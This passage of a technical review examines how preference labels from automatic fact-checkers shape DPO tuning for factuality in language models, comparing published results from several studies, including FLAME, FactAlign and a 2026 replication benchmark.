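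A mixed scheme scores every pair with a cheap verifier and sends only the close pairs to a costly one. With two responses per prompt, about half of the pairs have a measured gap below .1, and about 37% of those are in the wrong order. If a perfect verifier corrected them all, label noise would fall from 25% to about 7%. But the same money could pay for labeling more prompts with the cheap verifier. By the exchange rate above, the costly check is worth buying only if it costs less than about four times as much as the cheap one. Close pairs also have small true gaps, so correcting them teaches the model less than this calculation assumes.

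Little of this has a direct test. Xie and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Gu and colleagues each used a single scoring method for all responses in a training set, so their results don't show how a mixed scheme would perform. Gu and colleagues did test how to choose prompts. They trained on different numbers of topics and of questions per topic, with ANAH-v2 as judge:

| Total questions | Topics | Questions per topic | Score |
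|---|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 894 | 3 | 65.0% |
| 2,682 | 2,682 | 1 | 69.0% |
| 5,364 | 1,788 | 3 | 71.6% |
| 5,364 | 2,682 | 2 | 73.0% |
| 8,046 | 2,682 | 3 | 77.5% |

For the same number of questions, covering more topics improved results by 4.0 points in the smaller comparison and 1.5 points in the larger. These results don't show how many responses to sample per question.

Reusing labeled responses from another model would reduce labeling costs, but it improved the score less. Llama scored 59.4% after training on pairs written by InternLM2-7B, another open model, compared with 77.5% after training on pairs of its own responses and 49.2% without training. A builder who wants the full benefit has to label new pairs of responses for each new model.

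The calculations above assume random errors. Systematic errors can produce wide score margins, so rechecking only close pairs would miss many of them. It therefore makes sense to spend part of the budget for the costly verifier on a random sample of all pairs, including the wide ones, and to look for a common cause among the pairs whose labels reverse.

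## What the labels do to the tuned model

A tuned model can improve for reasons that have little to do with its labels, because factuality tuning usually also changes the prompts, the answer format and the text the model imitates before DPO. Few experiments come close to isolating the effect of the labels, which requires comparing two models that differ only in how their training responses were ranked.

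### Two sets of labels for the same responses

One that does dates from 2023. Tian and colleagues ordered their sampled responses in two ways. The first used FActScore and Wikipedia. The second used the model's own confidence: GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times, and the share of answers in the largest matching group became the claim's score. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per response for Llama-2-7B, as counted by FActScore:

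| Training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| DPO, confidence labels | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |
| DPO, retrieval labels | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |

Both kinds of labels left about two errors per biography, but the number of correct claims rose by almost five with retrieval labels and fell by about one with confidence labels. Llama-1-7B also made more correct claims with retrieval labels than with confidence labels (14.81 against 10.59), although it made slightly more errors too (3.75 against 2.94). One plausible reason is that confidence labels discourage some correct claims, because a true claim that the model states inconsistently gets a low confidence score even if Wikipedia supports it.

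The comparison favors the retrieval labels because FActScore both ordered those pairs and counted the claims afterward. To check for this, Tian and colleagues paid people to count the facts and errors in responses from Llama-1-7B:

| Responses | People, before | People, after | FActScore, before | FActScore, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | .582 | .846 | .669 | .921 |
| Medical answers | .662 | .838 | .534 | .806 |

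"Before" is the model trained by imitation only, and "after" is the same model after DPO with retrieval labels. For biographies, FActScore's scores were higher than the human evaluators', but the gains were nearly equal (.252 and .264), so it is very unlikely that the model had only learned to exploit the automatic scorer. Because the evaluators counted the facts themselves, their check covers the extraction of facts as well as the verdicts on them.

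For medical answers, human evaluators found a gain of .176, compared with .272 when measured with FActScore, so about a third of the automatic gain may come from text that suits the scorer better. The human check is also limited because, as described earlier, evaluators used the same Wikipedia articles as FActScore. It didn't include the confidence-labeled model, so we don't know whether people would have found the retrieval labels better.

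Training on the labels also changed the models' writing style. Tian and colleagues describe the tuned models' sentences as simpler and more direct, and some biographies no longer presented events in a natural order. GPT-4 judged the retrieval-labeled model less conversational than its predecessor in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. Although nobody labeled the pairs for tone, plain statements may be easier to extract and verify, which would make them more common in the chosen responses.

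The gain was smaller when tuning started from a chat model. Tuning on retrieval labels raised the precision of Llama-2-7B-Chat from .748 to .831 on biographies and from .636 to .682 on medical answers. This cut the error rate on biographies by a third, compared with almost two thirds for the model that had only imitated sampled responses. Later studies mostly start from chat models, so the smaller figures are a better guide to their likely results.

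### Better responses that make the model worse

Even a correctly ordered pair can do harm. Lin and colleagues showed this in 2024 with the biography experiment mentioned at the start, in which the chosen responses came from a model that could read retrieved Wikipedia passages. The counts of supported and unsupported claims make clearer what happened to Llama-2 7B:

| Training | Precision | Supported | Unsupported |
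|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Then DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Imitating biographies written with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Then DPO, retrieval preferred to no retrieval | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

In the last row, the model lost less than one supported claim per biography and gained 11 unsupported ones. This fits Lin and colleagues' explanation that the retrieved text contained facts the model didn't know. The chosen biographies would have contained many exact names and dates that the model couldn't have produced itself. DPO can teach the model to write such details more often, but can't teach it the right ones for people who weren't in the training set.

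Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation. Lin and colleagues did not score these pairs individually, so some of the biographies written with retrieval were probably less accurate than their partners. But retrieval had made the biographies much more accurate on average, so most pairs should have been labeled correctly, and randomly reversing a minority of pairs only weakens training.

Gu and colleagues found the same effect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred responses and withheld it for the others. DPO with masking lowered the share of correct sentences from 49.2% to 39.4%. FActScore, the second judge, fell from 19.4% to 16.2%. They suggest a different cause, which is that the model wrote the two responses in each pair from different prompts.

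Length could also be part of the cause. Gu and colleagues' counts imply that the average answer grew from about 5 sentences to 13, and Lin and colleagues' model went from 37 claims per biography to 48. If the responses written with documents were longer, DPO would have taught the model to write more, and it would have filled the extra length with guesses once it ran out of facts. Training on pairs of equal length would help separate the three explanations. All three support sampling both responses from the model being tuned, under the same prompt.

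### What the pairs add to the rest of the training

FLAME, the full method of Lin and colleagues, changes both the imitation stage and the preference pairs. For prompts that call for facts, the model imitates its own answers instead of human ones, and DPO uses factuality pairs in addition to pairs ranked by how well a response follows instructions. The published results for Llama-2 70B let us separate the two changes. The first three columns of scores are factual precision on different sets of prompts:

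| Imitation data | Factuality pairs | Biographies | General instructions | Knowledge questions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | No | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0% |
| Human answers | Yes | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 51.7% |
| Own answers on factual prompts | No | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 | 50.4% |
| Own answers on factual prompts | Yes | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2% |

Lin and colleagues report that FLAME scores 5.6 points higher than standard alignment on biographies. The new imitation data accounts for 4.0 of those points, and adding factuality pairs for only 1.6. The pairs matter more on the other two sets, where they add between 3.4 and 4.8 points. Adding them doesn't reduce the win rate, probably because more than four fifths of all the pairs were still about following instructions.

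These gains came from noisy labels. When Lin and colleagues ranked responses by number of errors, the ranking from their automatic scorer had a Kendall correlation of .34 with the ranking from human annotators. If ties are ignored, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 67% of response pairs. The responses answered different prompts, so agreement on two answers to the same prompt could be higher or lower.

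A larger gain, with a clear cost, appears in the DPO baseline of Chen and colleagues. They used the labels twice, first to choose the most precise of ten responses for imitation and then to order the pairs. The figures are averages over six sets of prompts:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
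| After imitation and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

Precision rose by 22.8 points in total, about half of it from the preference pairs. The pairs also restored the detail that imitation had removed, which fits the rule that both responses in a pair must have similar lengths. But GPT-4o chose the tuned model's answers over the untuned model's only 37.8% of the time.

The win rate fell most where precision rose most. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult prompts checked by people, DPO raised precision from 26.6% to 50.9% and the number of supported claims from 7.1 to 16.4, but the win rate fell from 54.9% to 30.1%. On biographies, precision rose from 36.5% to 46.6% and the win rate fell from 56.5% to 48.3%. The DPO model probably more than doubled its supported claims on Factory-Hard by making easier claims. This would match the filler seen in online training, although Chen and colleagues did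 not count filler claims in the DPO model's answers.

To guard against a model that merely suits its scorer, Chen and colleagues used their faster version of VeriScore only during training and the original, which relies on different models, for the final evaluation. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from quirks of one verifier. However, both versions define claims in the same way and search the web, so filler would raise the score under either. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation, and they acknowledge that training could still favor responses that this kind of scorer rates highly.

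Tuning for factuality doesn't have to lower quality. In Liu and colleagues' blind comparison of hospital summaries, the two researchers preferred the tuned model's draft overall in 51 of 100 judgments and the original model's in 19. They had no clear preference in the other 30. Filler is less likely to help there because the patient's records limit what a summary can say.

### Five methods on one model

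The studies above use different models, prompts and scorers, so we can't compare their gains directly. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to put such methods on equal terms. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five methods and scored every version with the original VeriScore. FLAME and FactAlign are the two that learn from offline labels:

| Prompts and model | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
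|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, untuned | 27.6 | 12.0 | .351 | .283 |
| Biographies, FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | .338 | .294 |
| Biographies, FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | .343 | .284 |
| General instructions, untuned | 29.4 | 19.9 | .618 | .491 |
| General instructions, FLAME | 26.6 | 18.2 | .621 | .500 |
| General instructions, FactAlign | 28.1 | 18.1 | .598 | .484 |

None of the differences in precision is statistically significant, so the results don't show that tuning improved accuracy. The tuned models did say somewhat less. FLAME's recall was significantly lower than the untuned model's on both sets of prompts, and FactAlign's was significantly lower on general instructions.

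Among the other three methods, two results were significantly better than the untuned model, both on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. Neither is much of an improvement. FAITH had higher precision, but its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO gained .017 in F1@20, but the gain disappears when K is 23 instead of 20.

FLAME looks more cautious than the untuned model on short questions. It declined 851 of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, up from 812. Its wrong answers fell from about 154 to 117, and its correct answers from 34 to 32. The labels don't seem to be the cause, because the model already declined 860 questions after the imitation stage, before it had seen any preference pairs.

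Amatya and colleagues also tested the imitation stage on long answers, which isolates the effect of the pairs. DPO changed FLAME's precision from .334 to .338 on biographies and from .594 to .621 on general instructions. These changes aren't significant either, but the second is in the same direction as the gain Lin and colleagues published.

The researchers also retrained each method in something close to its original setup:

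| Method | Measure | Published | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography precision, gain over standard alignment | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard alignment | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100, gain on Gemma-2B | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision, gain | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FactGRPO | General instructions precision, gain | +19.5 | +2.8 |

Amatya and colleagues partly reproduced the FLAME result. In their replication, standard DPO lowered biography precision by 2.3 points, while DPO with factuality pairs lowered it by 0.4. The published losses were 2.4 and 1.6 points. Factuality pairs thus seem to offset some of the damage that instruction pairs do, but they don't make the model more factual than it was before DPO. The claim that adding factuality pairs doesn't reduce helpfulness did not hold up, although the replication had to substitute both scoring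 models and the final judge.

FactAlign probably failed because the retrained version left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in with their factuality labels. In their own test without that data, F1@100 also did not improve, going from 61.74 to 61.33. Most of the published improvement on Gemma-2B therefore seems to depend on the general data, perhaps because it leads the model to write long answers, which score higher on F1@100.

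The FactAlign model that Huang and Chen released did better. On 190 prompts, it made about as many claims as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but precision rose from .675 to .730. Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, and supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4. This is good independent evidence that such training can make a model more accurate without making it say less, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the factuality labels from that of the general data.

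### How far the null result reaches

The common benchmark is a fair comparison of what these methods achieve at a small scale, but it is a weak test of the labels. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary by chance. As in the FactGRPO runs described earlier, they updated only low-rank adapters, a small set of added parameters, and they generally used smaller training budgets than the original studies.

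Amatya and colleagues also left out the feature of FLAME that its pilot study had identified as most important, which was training the model to imitate its own answers. For the imitation stage, they reused answers from Llama-2-70B and from people instead of generating them with the 8-billion-parameter model being tuned. After this stage, the model's precision was lower than the untuned model's on both sets of prompts. Preference tuning therefore started from a less precise model, a problem that Lin and colleagues had designed FLAME to avoid.

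Another finding suggests that the training didn't work as intended. Amatya and colleagues scored each model's responses with each method's reward. Under FLAME's reward, the untuned model scored 1.13 points per thousand words and the FLAME model 1.04, a significant difference. They conclude that the rewards depend on length, format or brevity rather than factuality. But if the FLAME model scores lower on the measure used to order its pairs, DPO may have failed to teach it that order. In that case, the benchmark results don't show what would happen to a model that had learned it. The division by length complicates both readings, since FLAME ranks whole responses by their precision.

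The study did not include the recipe of Tian and colleagues. The closest thing to a test on the same base model comes from Gu and colleagues, who used that recipe as a baseline. They trained it on questions from their own dataset and then asked for biographies, which were not part of the training set:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3% |
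| DPO, FActScore labels | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0% |
| DPO with masking, sentence labels | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4% |

With FActScore labels, the model dropped almost eight incorrect claims per biography and only one correct claim. This is a clear gain for a model for which Amatya and colleagues found none, but its size is uncertain because FActScore both ordered the pairs and measured the result. The last row doesn't have this problem, because a different annotator made the sentence labels. In that row, the model removed about half of its errors but also lost more than a quarter of its correct claims.

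The two studies differ in their scorers, evidence and training, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Scoring Gu and colleagues' models with web search, or Amatya and colleagues' models with FActScore, would remove two of the three differences. The Wikipedia check described earlier does part of this, and in it FLAME scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than the untuned model.

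### Experiments that change only the labels

A cleaner approach keeps the prompts, responses and training fixed and changes only the order of the pairs. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) includes such a test for a model with 4 billion parameters that reads images as well as text. The model learned from pairs ordered by a verifier and then took MMMU, a set of exam questions about images. The scores are averages over three runs:

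| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| DPO on the verifier's pairs, without selection | .505 |
| Robust DPO | .520 |
| DPO on selected prompts, verifier's order | .540 |
| DPO on the same prompts, correct order | .548 |

Plain DPO made the model worse. Selecting prompts raised the score by .035, and correcting every remaining label added only .008, which is no more than the reported variation between runs. Most of the avoidable damage therefore came from prompts that the selection rule removed. These results are for exam questions, which have definite answers. We can't assume the same proportions for long responses, where nobody knows the correct order of each pair.

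For long answers, the nearest equivalent is an experiment by Tian and colleagues on their confidence labels. To measure confidence, a program has to decide which of the sampled answers to a question match. They compared simple word matching with GPT-3.5 for this step and were surprised that GPT-3.5 produced worse labels. When they based the score on the largest matching group, the tuned model's precision on biographies was .840 with word matching and .794 with GPT-3.5. Word matching also did better with a second confidence formula, and with both formulas on medical answers.

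They suspect that word matching errs in one direction, making the sampled answers look less varied than they are, while GPT-3.5 can err in either direction. As with the cheaper verifiers discussed earlier, a scorer can be more accurate on average and still label pairs less well.

The same experiments show how much the extraction method can matter. When Tian and colleagues checked names and other entities in biographies instead of full claims, precision after tuning was .693 rather than .840. On medical answers, checking noun phrases gave the same precision as checking full claims, .673. These experiments didn't use retrieval, but retrieval-based pipelines also have an extraction step before verification.

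Lin and colleagues changed a retrieval-based scorer so that a model first decided which sentences in a response needed checking, to keep remarks like "Of course" from affecting the score. With this filter, biography precision after training was 42.9, down from 45.0 without it. Precision was 42.3 without any factuality pairs, so the filter removed most of their benefit. Lin and colleagues blame mistakes by the sentence classifier.

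But giving a scorer better input doesn't always change the result. While retraining KnowRL, Amatya and colleagues found a formatting fault that cut the number of claims reaching its factuality reward from 11.8 to 5.3 per response. After they fixed it, the model still refused 98% of questions by the end of training. Refusals stayed near 0.2% when they included the preliminary imitation stage and used a lower learning rate. This was online training, where a model can drift much further than with fixed pairs, but it shows that training settings can matter more than label quality.

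No published study of labeling with retrieved evidence appears to change only the knowledge source, or only the verifier while keeping the claims and evidence fixed. Xie and colleagues changed the search tools along with the verifier when they tested FenCE. Gu and colleagues changed the unit, the verifier and the evidence together when they replaced FActScore labels with sentence labels. So we can calculate how many pairs a better verifier should correct, but we have no direct evidence of how much more factual the tuned model would become.

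### How many prompts, and which ones

The effect of the amount of labeled data has been better tested. Gu and colleagues found that adding topics helped more than adding questions about the same topics. Going from one third of the topics to two thirds added 6.5 points, and the final third added 6.0, so the benefit had not leveled off when their data ran out.

They also tested whether the choice of topics to label matters. They represented each topic as a list of numbers taken from a language model, so that similar topics had similar numbers. Then they split the training topics into those near the test topics and those far from them. With Llama's own representation, the model trained on near topics scored 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for far topics. With representations from two other models, the difference was less than one point, about the same as between two random groups.

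The pattern was weaker in InternLM2-7B, where the difference was 2.4 points with its own representation and at most 1.3 with the others. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that each model organizes topics in its own way, and that correcting a model on one topic also affects nearby topics. In practice, this suggests choosing prompts that the model itself represents as similar to those it will face. But the groups chosen with other representations also differed from each other by up to three points, so the 4.5-point difference should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

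All of these scores come from ANAH-v2, which also labeled the pairs. More data could partly teach the model what ANAH-v2 accepts, and the topic experiments don't have a second judge to rule this out.

### New knowledge or better choices

A preference label contains no facts, so it is fair to ask whether tuning changes what a model knows or only which of its possible answers it gives. Gu and colleagues approached this by sampling several answers per question and keeping the one that ANAH-v2 scored highest:

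| Answers sampled | Untuned | After DPO with masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 70.7% |
| 16 | 73.4% | 89.8% |
| 64 | 76.9% | 92.8% |
| 256 | 81.0% | 94.1% |

The best of 16 answers from the untuned model scores slightly higher than a single answer from the tuned one. Much of the gain from tuning could therefore come from making good answers more likely, without adding any knowledge. In the hospital study, Liu and colleagues similarly found that having the original model write eight summaries and keeping the best was competitive with their tuned model, which writes only one.

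Gu and colleagues go further and argue that tuning changed how the model stores its knowledge. They reason that if tuning only made answers the model could already give more likely, the untuned model should catch up as it gets more attempts, and it doesn't within 256 attempts. However, the gap narrows from 22.9 points to 13.1. The tuned model also writes about four sentences per answer instead of five, and a shorter answer is easier to get entirely right. A model that had learned to leave out doubtful sentences could produce the same results.

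Tests that require the model to recall specific facts favor this simpler explanation. FLAME and FactAlign each answered 32 of the 1,000 SimpleQA questions correctly, two fewer than the untuned model. When the Binary RAR model had to answer every short question, it was only as accurate as before training.
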